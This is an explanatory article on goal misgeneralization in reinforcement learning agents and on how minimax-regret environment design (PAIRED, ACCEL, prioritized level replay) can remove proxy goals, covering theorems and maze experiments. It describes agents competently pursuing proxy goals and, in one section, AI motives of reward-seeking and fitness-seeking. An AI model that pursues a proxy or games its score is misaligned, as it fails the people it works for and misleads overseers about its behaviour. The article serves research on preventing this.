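# Environment diversity in agent training: how it removes proxy goals and whether it strengthens general goal pursuit

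## Proxy goals, varied environments and the two claims about them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some of what it does, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Designers choose the reward to express their goal, but the agent may learn to pursue a different one because it earned the same reward in every training environment. Researchers have proposed more varied training environments to prevent this. Some argue that variety also favours agents that are good at pursuing goals in general. The usual starting point is a small video game called CoinRun.

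### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the episode (a single play of the game). Nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated layouts of this game. The layouts differed a good deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to play well. When the researchers then placed the coin at random reachable spots, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

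Collecting the coin was the true goal, meaning the reward function the designers intended the agent to pursue. "Run to the right-hand end" was a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but not elsewhere. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it if and only if it reached the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this case to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what the designers want.

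It is less clear exactly what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues compared two candidates, "move right" and "move to the wall", by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on those values. An agent's "goal" is therefore primarily a description of its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it that way and does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal.

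### Failing in capability and failing in goal

Agents also fail in new situations simply because they no longer act competently. A CoinRun agent that dies or gets stuck halfway shows a failure of capability, whereas one that dodges every enemy and reaches the end without the coin has pursued the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an "expert" bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as skilfully and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included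 its past rewards. It scored well below zero, while an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

A competent agent with the wrong goal can therefore do more harm than an incompetent one, and the usual ways of fixing incompetence may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of what earns reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a better model of the world could make the failure worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

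### How much variety, and of what kind

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin at a random position in some share of the training layouts. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of layouts was enough to greatly reduce goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. For comparison, they worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident on its way to the end of the level.

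Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They varied how far the coin could move rather than how often it moved. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the layout later found coins placed anywhere in the layout.

These early results are encouraging, but they come from one simple game, and 2% is not enough in every environment. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. As they let the cheese appear in a larger region around that corner, the agent did better on fully random positions, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In later work on grid mazes, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues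 (2025) also found that ordinary training on a fixed mix of layouts can leave the proxy goal in place when layouts that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare.

The kind of variety mattered more than the amount. The original 100,000 layouts were already diverse, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They even list ordinary diversity among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, because an agent that trains on too few layouts tends to memorize sequences of moves and then fails in capability instead. What the original training lacked was distinguishing levels, that is, levels in which pursuing the proxy goal can cost return under the true goal. ("Can", because an agent running to the right may still bump into the coin.)

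A grid game from Shah and colleagues shows the same effect without moving any object. The agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to value shields. In longer episodes, they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Training on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

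In all these cases the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. They give the hypothetical example of an assistant that learned to book Alice's dinners with friends before the Covid-19 pandemic, and keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic when she wants video calls. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in some of the training environments.

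### Regret and the automatic design of levels

One response is to let an algorithm look for the missing situations. This requires some vocabulary, which here follows Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

A level is one concrete configuration of an environment, such as a single maze layout or a single CoinRun course with the coin in a particular place. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each situation, it gives the probability of each action. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Regret is the best expected return possible in a level minus the return the agent's policy gets there. If V(π; θ) stands for the expected return of policy π in level θ, then

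regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where π′ ranges over all possible policies.

Suppose the coin lies halfway along a CoinRun level and the agent runs past it. Its return is 0 and the best possible return is close to 10, so its regret is close to 10. With the coin at the far end, the same agent has a regret near 0. Regret is also 0 if no policy could reach the coin, even though the agent's return is 0 as well. High regret therefore identifies levels where the agent does badly but could have done better.

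Domain randomization trains an agent on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, as was done with the CoinRun agents above. The usual aim is to maximize average return, so rare kinds of levels have little effect on the result. In unsupervised environment design (UED), an automatic adversary instead keeps choosing or generating new levels as the agent learns. The version relevant here selects levels with high regret. Its training objective, minimax expected regret, minimizes the worst-case expected regret over all level distributions.

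In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a decision rule: choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used this rule to generate training environments. They were originally concerned with capability, and hoped for a curriculum that would grow harder by itself and agents that could cope with unfamiliar environments. Domain randomization places obstacles at random and rarely produces anything like a maze, while an adversary trained only to lower the agent's return builds unsolvable mazes. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the main one and rewards the adversary for the gap between the two agents' returns, an estimate of regret. An unsolvable maze gives the adversary no reward because both agents fail in it. If faster solutions bring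 more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the main agent cannot yet solve, so the difficulty rises as the agent improves. On two difficult hand-made mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomization never succeeded. Neither test was designed to distinguish a true goal from a proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later made the link to proxy goals. They observed that an agent with a proxy goal has high regret precisely in distinguishing levels, so an adversary that searches for high-regret levels should find them without anyone having to specify the proxy. They also prove a version of this claim for an idealized form of the training.

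### Varying the levels and varying the tasks

"Diverse environments" can refer to two things. Level diversity means that layouts and circumstances vary while the goal stays the same. For example, the coin in CoinRun can be moved around, but the agent is still rewarded for getting it. Task diversity means that what counts as success varies between environments. The sphere game does this in a simple way by randomly choosing a new order for visiting the spheres in each episode, so a visit that earned reward in one episode may earn a penalty in the next.

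The boundary depends partly on how one describes the goal. One could say that the sphere game has a single unchanging goal, "visit whatever earns reward", which is roughly how Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal. A description that broad makes almost any collection of tasks a single task. An agent might learn this broad goal, but the sphere agent instead learned to follow its partner. Following worked for every visiting order as long as the partner was an expert, so changing the success condition did not prevent the agent from learning this proxy.

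### Two meanings of general goal pursuit

The idea that breadth makes agents better at pursuing goals in general is also ambiguous. It can mean that agents develop a capacity for run-time search, in which a trained model itself searches over possible actions or plans while it acts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system does this depends on its internal workings, so behaviour alone may not settle the question. For example, a maze agent might reach the cheese by computing a route before it moves or by applying learned reactions at each corner. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate learned search, and the CoinRun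 agent may well have been only a set of reactions that carried it to the right.

The other meaning is a motive to succeed or to score, whatever the task. Its best-known form is reward-seeking, which is reasoning about how one's behaviour is scored and acting to raise the score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Reward-seeking differs from local skill, which is competence in one environment that does not depend on reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, distinguishes the two and assumes that each can carry over to other environments. Moving beyond toy models, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the CoinRun case and proposes a way to measure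 reward-seeking.

An agent can be capable of search without being motivated to score well. A planner that works out the shortest route to a coin uses a general capacity to pursue a narrow goal, and it need not represent its score at all. Evidence that diverse training produces search is therefore not, on its own, evidence that it produces reward-seeking.

### The two claims

The first claim is that diversity removes narrow proxies, and the second is that it strengthens general goal pursuit, in one or both of the senses above. Hubinger and colleagues make a version of each in the same paper, although the first gives reason for hope about varied training and the second reason for concern. They argue that wrong objectives are more likely to survive when the training environment contains too little information to tell them from the right one, and also that diverse environments favour models that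 search while they act. They qualify the first claim by noting that a more complex environment contains more potential proxies, and that a good proxy saves the agent computation, so added complexity may also create some pressure towards proxy goals.

The two claims are compatible because training rewards what an agent does, whatever produced the behaviour. If CoinRun includes enough levels that distinguish running to the right from reaching the coin, an agent that only runs to the right no longer earns reward reliably. Training could still produce any agent that reliably reaches the coin. Such an agent might react to the sight of a coin, plan a route to it, or (if it were sophisticated enough) work out what earns points and do that. All of these agents would have low regret, because regret is measured in the reward they obtain. Removing the narrow proxy therefore doesn't determine which of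 them training will produce, which is the subject of the second claim.

Removing proxy goals and strengthening general goal pursuit may require different kinds of variety. When the coin is moved, an agent that always runs to the right loses reward, but one that pursues only coins can still earn full reward. If one environment rewards collecting coins and another rewards opening chests, pursuing coins is no longer enough, and the agent needs either several separate goals or something more general. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* allows for both outcomes. Its list of motives that could fit training as well as possible includes the pursuit of fitness itself and "kludges", which are patchworks of narrower motives that together produce the same successful behaviour.

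## Why minimax regret rules out a proxy goal that expected return allows

Average return gives little weight to rare levels, whereas a worst-case objective can put all of its weight on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this difference to prove two theorems. The first shows that an agent with close to the best average return in training may still pursue a proxy goal that makes it perform very badly in deployment. The second shows that this cannot happen if the agent's worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible.

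### Levels that can expose a proxy goal

The theory assumes a finite set of levels and an agent that can see which level it is in, as when a maze agent sees the whole map. As before, V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal. For a distribution Λ over levels, V(π; Λ) is the average of these returns, and regret is averaged in the same way:

regret(π; Λ) = average over levels θ drawn from Λ of [max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)].

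This formula compares the agent with the best policy for each level separately, which might seem unfair to an agent that has only one policy. But because the agent sees the level, a single policy can look at the level and then act as the best policy for that level would. Call this policy π\*. It is optimal in every level at once, so the formula simplifies to

regret(π; Λ) = V(π\*; Λ) − V(π; Λ).

Regret over a distribution is therefore how far the agent's average return falls below the best possible average. It also follows that π\* has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The proofs below rely mainly on these two facts.

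Levels differ in whether pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the true reward. In one example, a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese, while the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the top left corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. Training in such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

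A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. For example, if the cheese is not in the corner, the mouse could run to the corner and stay there until time runs out. Other policies that are optimal for the proxy goal may still do well under the true goal. If walls cut off the corner, no policy can earn any return under the proxy goal, so every policy is optimal for it, including some that ignore the cheese and others that happen to collect it. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels only "possibly" distinguishing.

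With C = 0, every level is either non-distinguishing or C-distinguishing. With a larger C, there can also be levels in between, where pursuing the proxy goal loses some return but never more than C. The theorem about expected return covers only distributions without these intermediate levels.

The share of levels that are C-distinguishing rises from α in training to β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely encounters a conflict between the two goals until after training.

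### Why expected return lets the proxy through

Training has limited time and computing power, so it rarely finds the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training produces some policy within a small margin ε of the best, without specifying which. They also scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

Their Theorem 1 concerns training that maximizes expected return on a fixed distribution, as domain randomization does. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

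- comes within ε of the best expected return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls short of the best expected return in deployment by more than βC.

The proof constructs this policy level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy copies one that is optimal for the proxy goal but loses more than C under the true goal. The definition of a C-distinguishing level guarantees that such a policy exists. In every other level, it copies any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal.

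In training, the constructed policy loses no return in the non-distinguishing levels, since whatever is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the average loss is at most α, which is no larger than ε, and the policy counts as near-optimal. In deployment, the policy still loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than C in each distinguishing level. These now make up a share β, so the average loss is more than βC.

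For example, suppose that one training level in 200 is distinguishing (α = 0.005) and that training gets within ε = 0.01 of the best return. In deployment, nine levels in ten are distinguishing (β = 0.9), and the proxy policy loses more than C = 0.8 in each of them. In training, the proxy policy loses at most 0.005 on average, which is within the margin of 0.01. In deployment, it loses on average more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the full range of returns.

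The failure depends on the margin ε as well as on how rare distinguishing levels are. With perfect optimization, ε is 0, and the condition α ≤ ε holds only if training contains no distinguishing levels. Longer training should reduce ε, and it slightly reduced misgeneralization in one of the maze environments where Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it. A larger share of distinguishing levels also helps. The proxy policy in the example loses 0.8α in training, which is more than αC, so the margin of 0.01 excludes it once α reaches 0.0125. A policy that follows the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels could still fall within the margin.

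Theorem 1 shows that goal misgeneralization can happen, not that it will. The policies within ε of the best expected return also include π\*, which pursues the true goal perfectly, and many others. The policy that training produces depends on the learning algorithm, the network and the way the agent receives its observations, none of which the theorem models. An algorithm might reliably learn to go for the cheese from a handful of examples, but the theorem shows that we can't rely on a good average score as evidence that it did.

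### Why minimax regret does not

Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for imperfect training in the same way under minimax expected regret. Their Theorem 2 states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its expected return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any mix of levels from the same set.

The proof starts from π\*, which has zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution. Regret over a distribution is the shortfall in average return, so the policy's average return in deployment is at most ε below the best possible.

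In the numerical example, the adversary can put all its weight on distinguishing levels, where the proxy policy has a regret of more than 0.8. The objective allows a regret of at most 0.01, so it excludes the proxy policy. Any policy within that limit loses at most 0.01 in deployment, compared with the loss of more than 0.72 that expected return allowed.

This proof does not depend on the proxy goal or on the values of α, β and C, so designers do not need to guess what the proxy goal is. For the same reason, the guarantee covers only lost return. A policy that pursues a proxy goal can still qualify if doing so never reduces its return by more than ε in any level.

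Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. Any policy within ε of the best expected return under every possible distribution of levels is also within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. So anyone who wants a policy that is robust to every possible shift in the distribution of levels is in effect looking for one with low worst-case regret, though other training methods might happen to find some of these policies.

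The converse also shows that one theorem's target is harder to reach than the other's, even though both use ε. Coming within 0.01 of the best average return over one distribution is much easier than coming within 0.01 of the best return in every level, so the same amount of training may achieve the first but not the second. Theorem 2 describes an agent that has already reached the harder target. It does not establish whether training will get there or how long that would take.

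The guarantee also depends on which levels the adversary can choose. If the adversary could vary everything in CoinRun except the coin's position, an agent that runs to the right would have almost no regret in any available level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, for instance in a simulator or a learned world model. They also assume that the reward is reliable there.

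### Why the worst return is not enough

An alternative to minimax regret is to train the agent for the highest possible return in its worst level, but an adversary that looks for low returns also finds levels in which every agent gets a low return. It should still find distinguishing levels, because an agent with a proxy goal gets a low return in them.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two policies in two levels. The table gives each policy's returns and adds its worst return and worst regret.

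| Policy | Return in level 1 | Return in level 2 | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Policy B is the sensible choice, since it gains 100 in level 1 and gives up only 1 in level 2. But A has the better worst return, 0 compared with B's −1, because of level 2, where no policy can score above 0. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the policy's own return, so B's loss of 1 in level 2 counts for little, while A's failure in level 1 counts in full.

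Unsolvable mazes are again the extreme case. If the adversary can choose one and the game has no negative rewards, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. An agent that always finds reachable cheese therefore scores the same under this objective as one that runs to the corner or stands still. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that some policy that maximizes worst-case return does no better in deployment than the lowest return that is at least the best return possible in the adversary's levels. This lowest return can be 0 when unsolvable levels exist.

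Abdel Sadek and colleagues also modified the adversaries that search for high regret to search for low return instead. The trained agents failed in distinguishing levels and did badly even in levels where the proxy and the true goal agree. In the cheese maze, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the adversary's stock of levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the levels that the ordinary generator produced with the cheese in the corner. The researchers suspect that the agents failed mainly because they almost never received a reward to learn from. If so, the result is more a failure of training than an example of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal, although the theory allows for both.

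The same contrast appears outside reinforcement learning. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) considers a model that has to do well on several data distributions, some noisier than others. Minimizing the worst-case error tends to focus on the noisiest distribution, where even the best model makes many errors. In a constructed example with one noise-free and one noisy distribution, this approach leaves a worst-case regret of 0.21, whereas minimizing the worst-case regret leaves 0.03. However, there is always some distribution on which minimizing the worst-case error gives the lower regret.

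Dennis and colleagues also give an example in which maximizing expected return selects a policy that fails in one level, even when optimization is perfect. There are five levels, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. One policy earns 75 in every level. Each of five other policies earns 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. If all levels are equally likely, the five risky policies average 80 and beat the safe one. Changing the weights of the levels does not help, because at least one risky policy always averages 80 or more. Among these six policies, minimax regret selects the safe one, whose worst regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

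More generally, minimax regret provably selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. This matters for proxy goals because missing the cheese altogether is usually a clear failure, whereas taking a slightly longer route to it is not.

### When the agent cannot see the whole level

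This argument assumes that one policy can be optimal in every level, which requires the agent to tell the levels apart. Many agents cannot, for example because they see only their immediate surroundings. If two levels look identical but require different actions, no policy can be optimal in both. Some regret then remains whatever the agent learns, which researchers call irreducible regret.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how irreducible regret can mislead the adversary. In its example, some levels are T-shaped mazes where the agent cannot see which arm leads to the goal. The agent gains 1 point if it reaches the goal and loses 1 if it does not, so it can only guess, and its expected return is 0. An agent that knew the goal's location would get 1, so the regret is 1 and cannot be reduced. The other levels are ordinary mazes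 worth 0.9 points each, where regret can never exceed 0.9. A perfect adversary therefore eventually chooses only T-mazes, split equally between the two goal positions, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. The agent can then satisfy the minimax regret objective without ever learning to solve the ordinary mazes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust their guarantee for this. With partial observation, a policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret is within ε + g of the best expected return in deployment that an agent with the same limited view could achieve. The extra term is

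g = (lowest achievable worst-case regret) − (lowest achievable regret on the deployment distribution).

If the agent sees everything, both quantities are zero and the original theorem applies. In the T-maze example, suppose the agent is deployed only in ordinary mazes that a single policy could solve. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1 and the lowest achievable regret in deployment is 0, so g = 1. The bound allows the agent to lose up to 1 + ε, but the most it can lose in these mazes is 0.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even an agent that ran to a corner of every ordinary maze would satisfy it.

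Beukman and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments, although they did not study proxy goals. They used a training method that stores and replays high-regret levels, and gave it exact regret values. When T-mazes were available, the method trained the agent almost exclusively on them, and the agent then did poorly in ordinary mazes. In another game, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. The adversary could hide which lever was correct, which multiplied the reward by ten. For agents trained on high-regret levels, the answer was almost always hidden during training. They guessed correctly about 1 time in 64 when it was hidden, which is the best possible rate, but they also failed when the correct lever was visible.

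The effect was weaker when the adversary could blindfold the agent in a maze. Training again concentrated on the blindfolded levels, but the agent later solved many ordinary mazes. An agent can therefore still learn when the regret bound guarantees nothing.

Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy that applies minimax regret in stages. Training first finds a minimax regret policy. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels from the adversary's options, and minimizes the worst-case regret on the levels that remain. In theory, this repeats until the adversary has used every level. The agent keeps its original guarantee, and its worst-case regret on the remaining levels never rises from one stage to the next. With this method, agents in the lever game chose correctly whenever the answer was visible. Abdel Sadek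 and colleagues suggest a refinement of this kind to deal with the extra term g.

It is unclear how often the remedy is needed. Beukman and colleagues built their experiments to contain irreducible regret. They note that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are too imprecise for an adversary to target it. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex. Their method also requires knowing which sequences of observations and actions each level can produce, which may be impractical outside simple environments.

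### When the adversary misses some of the regret

Real adversaries do not find the worst distribution of levels for every policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first model this as a game in which both players are slightly suboptimal. The agent's regret is within ε of the lowest possible on the levels it currently faces, and the adversary could raise that regret by at most δ by choosing other levels. If the agent sees the whole level, the lowest possible regret on any distribution is zero, so its current regret is at most ε. Its worst-case regret is then at most ε + δ, and the rest of the proof of Theorem 2 holds with ε + δ in place of ε.

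They also consider an adversary that responds to each policy with levels whose regret is within η of the maximum. The same reasoning gives a bound of ε + η, so the guarantee weakens by at most the adversary's error. If the adversary in the numerical example comes within 0.05 of the maximum regret, the agent can lose at most 0.06 in deployment, and the proxy policy is still ruled out.

An adversary that never finds the distinguishing levels has a much larger error. Suppose it keeps using the original training mix, in which one level in 200 is distinguishing. The proxy policy's regret is at most 0.005 on that mix but would be above 0.8 on other levels. The adversary's error δ is therefore more than 0.795, and the bound is too loose to exclude the proxy policy. Regret-based training then protects against the proxy goal no better than domain randomization does.

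The theory also does not ensure that training will settle into a state where both errors are small. Beukman and colleagues point out that results of this kind hold only once the agent and the adversary have reached an equilibrium, in which neither can improve by changing only its own choice. Every finite game has such an equilibrium, but the learning algorithms are not guaranteed to reach it.

However, the adversary does not have to be nearly perfect to exclude a policy that follows the proxy in every distinguishing level. In the example, raising the share of these levels from 0.5% to 1.25% is enough, because the policy's average loss then exceeds the margin of 0.01. A policy that follows the proxy in only a tenth of the distinguishing levels is harder to exclude. If the adversary cannot tell which tenth and raises the share of all distinguishing levels equally, that share has to reach 12.5%.

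## What the maze experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three small maze games to test whether existing algorithms find the distinguishing levels that the regret guarantee depends on. They made these levels progressively rarer in training to find the point at which agents began to pursue the proxy. Regret-based methods prevented this with much rarer distinguishing levels than domain randomization needed. The exception was in the most complex game, where one regret-based method did worse than domain randomization because its estimate of regret was poor.

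### Three grid worlds

In each game the agent is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right on a 13-by-13 grid. The level generator places a wall on each square with 25% probability, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. The mouse sees the whole map, as the theorems assume.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Levels that mostly do not distinguish them | Levels that mostly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
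| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, touching the cheese or the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches a separate dish first gets no reward. The researchers also made the proxy easier to learn by including the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once.

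In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. A mouse that collects every key it can find loses little reward when there are three keys and ten chests, because it can use all the keys. When there are ten keys and three chests, it wastes time on keys it will never need. Delay alone reduces the reward only slightly, since a chest opened on step 100 is still worth about 0.9 points at the discount rate used. Most of the loss must therefore come from chests that the mouse has not opened when time runs out.

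Each training level came from the distinguishing generator with probability α and otherwise from the other generator. The researchers varied α from 0.00001 (one level in 100,000) to 0.1, and added 0 and 1 as baselines. They then tested every agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Some test levels are unsolvable (about 7% of the generator's output in Cheese in the Corner), so the score of the agents trained at α = 1 is a reasonable benchmark for the others.

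A low score on this test could also mean that the agent had become incompetent. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well the agents did in non-distinguishing levels, and the return they would have received in the test levels if the proxy goal had been the reward (the proxy return). The proxy is hard to define exactly in Keys and Chests, so there they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The agents did well in non-distinguishing levels, except for Keys and Chests agents that had never trained on such levels. The proxy return rose where the true return fell. This suggests that the low scores came mainly from agents pursuing the wrong goal rather than from a lack of capability.

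### How the algorithms choose levels

All the agents used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm. They trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. The methods differed only in how they chose the training levels.

Domain randomization draws a new batch of levels from the training mix for each update and trains the agent on it. The share of distinguishing levels stays at α throughout.

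Robust prioritized level replay keeps a stock of 4,096 levels. In about two rounds out of three, it draws new levels from the training mix and has the agent play them without learning from them. It estimates the agent's regret in each one and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. In the remaining rounds, it picks levels from the stock, favouring those with high estimated regret and, to a lesser extent, those not used recently. The agent trains on these levels, and the algorithm updates their estimates. This adversary can repeat a level any number of times, but it can only use levels that the generator has produced.

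After each round of training, ACCEL (short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just played, estimates the regret in each copy, and keeps the copies with high estimates. Each copy receives 12 random edits, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one (they never moved the cheese or the dish, for example), but they could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones.

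### Two ways of estimating regret

Both regret-based methods need to know how well the best possible policy would do in a level, which training does not normally reveal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators. The first, which they call "max-latest", uses the best result the agent has had so far:

estimated regret(π; θ) = highest return ever obtained in θ − average return of π in its latest episodes in θ.

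The other, "oracle-latest", replaces the first term with the true maximum:

estimated regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − average return of π in its latest episodes in θ.

A program solves each level to find the maximum possible return. In the cheese games, the program finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, and the maximum return is γ^(d−1), where γ = 0.999 is the discount factor. If no path exists, the maximum is 0. In Keys and Chests, the program checks 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests. A chest opened at step s adds γ^(s−1) to the return, and the program keeps the order with the highest total.

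Such a solver is rarely available outside small games. The researchers included it to simulate a better estimator than those available today. The best-so-far estimator represents what current methods can do.

### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training. About 1% was enough to prevent this in Cheese on a Dish, and 2% had been enough in CoinRun.

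In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal at α = 1%, and some did so at lower values. Prioritized level replay with the best-so-far estimator was the least robust of these methods across the three games. ACCEL with the exact estimator was the most robust, and its agents pursued the true goal in every game at every positive α tested.

Regret-based training took nearly twice as long on the same hardware, because the agent also has to play levels it does not learn from. This extra time does not explain its advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended domain randomization to 1.5 billion steps. At α = 0.1%, it gradually stopped producing misgeneralizing agents. At lower values of α, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did in 200 million steps.

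For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained agent from each configuration on 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Better methods and higher values of α produced agents that handled more positions, but some agents still did badly when the cheese was in certain places. A good average over 256 random levels can hide such failures.

The results also depended on how many times the agent's input included the dish's position. When it appeared only once, like the cheese's, every method was somewhat robust even at small values of α, including domain randomization. Repeating it made domain randomization much less robust but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This fits the theory, which leaves open whether the learning algorithm will find a proxy policy. The thresholds of 1% and 10% therefore depend on the design of these games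 and are a poor guide to how much variety another environment would need.

### How a few levels become many

The regret-based methods succeeded because their adversaries used distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded the share of distinguishing levels the adversaries used throughout training. It was above α for every combination of game and estimator except Keys and Chests with the best-so-far estimator.

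This can start from very few levels. An agent trains on 256 mazes in parallel and uses 32,768 steps per update, so a run of 200 million steps has about 6,100 updates and 1.6 million mazes. At α = 0.00001, only about 16 of those mazes would be distinguishing levels under domain randomization. ACCEL's generator also produces about 16, since on average it draws one fresh batch for every batch the agent trains on. But if one of these levels gets a high regret estimate, ACCEL can keep it, replay it and fill its stock with altered copies.

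Further experiments with the edits support this explanation. In one variant, the last edit to every copy reset it to a distinguishing level with probability α and to a non-distinguishing one otherwise. When α was small, almost every copy of a distinguishing level therefore lost the feature that made it useful. This variant performed worse than the original ACCEL, and a mixture of the two performed roughly between them.

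Amplification works only if there are some distinguishing levels to amplify. As α fell, so did the share of distinguishing levels that the adversaries used, and each of the weaker methods had a value of α below which its agents pursued the proxy. At α = 0, neither prioritized level replay nor the main version of ACCEL could obtain a distinguishing level.

A different set of edits removed this limit. The last edit to every copy now moved the cheese to a random square, moved both the cheese and the dish, or made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability. Even when the original training mix contained no distinguishing levels (α = 0), ACCEL filled its stock with them, with either estimator, and could prevent goal misgeneralization.

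This result is weaker than it may sound because every copy received an edit to the one feature that separates the true goal from the proxy, which made levels that distinguish the two common among the copies. The experiment shows that an adversary can recognize and keep such levels when its edits produce many of them, but not that it would discover the right feature among thousands of possible changes.

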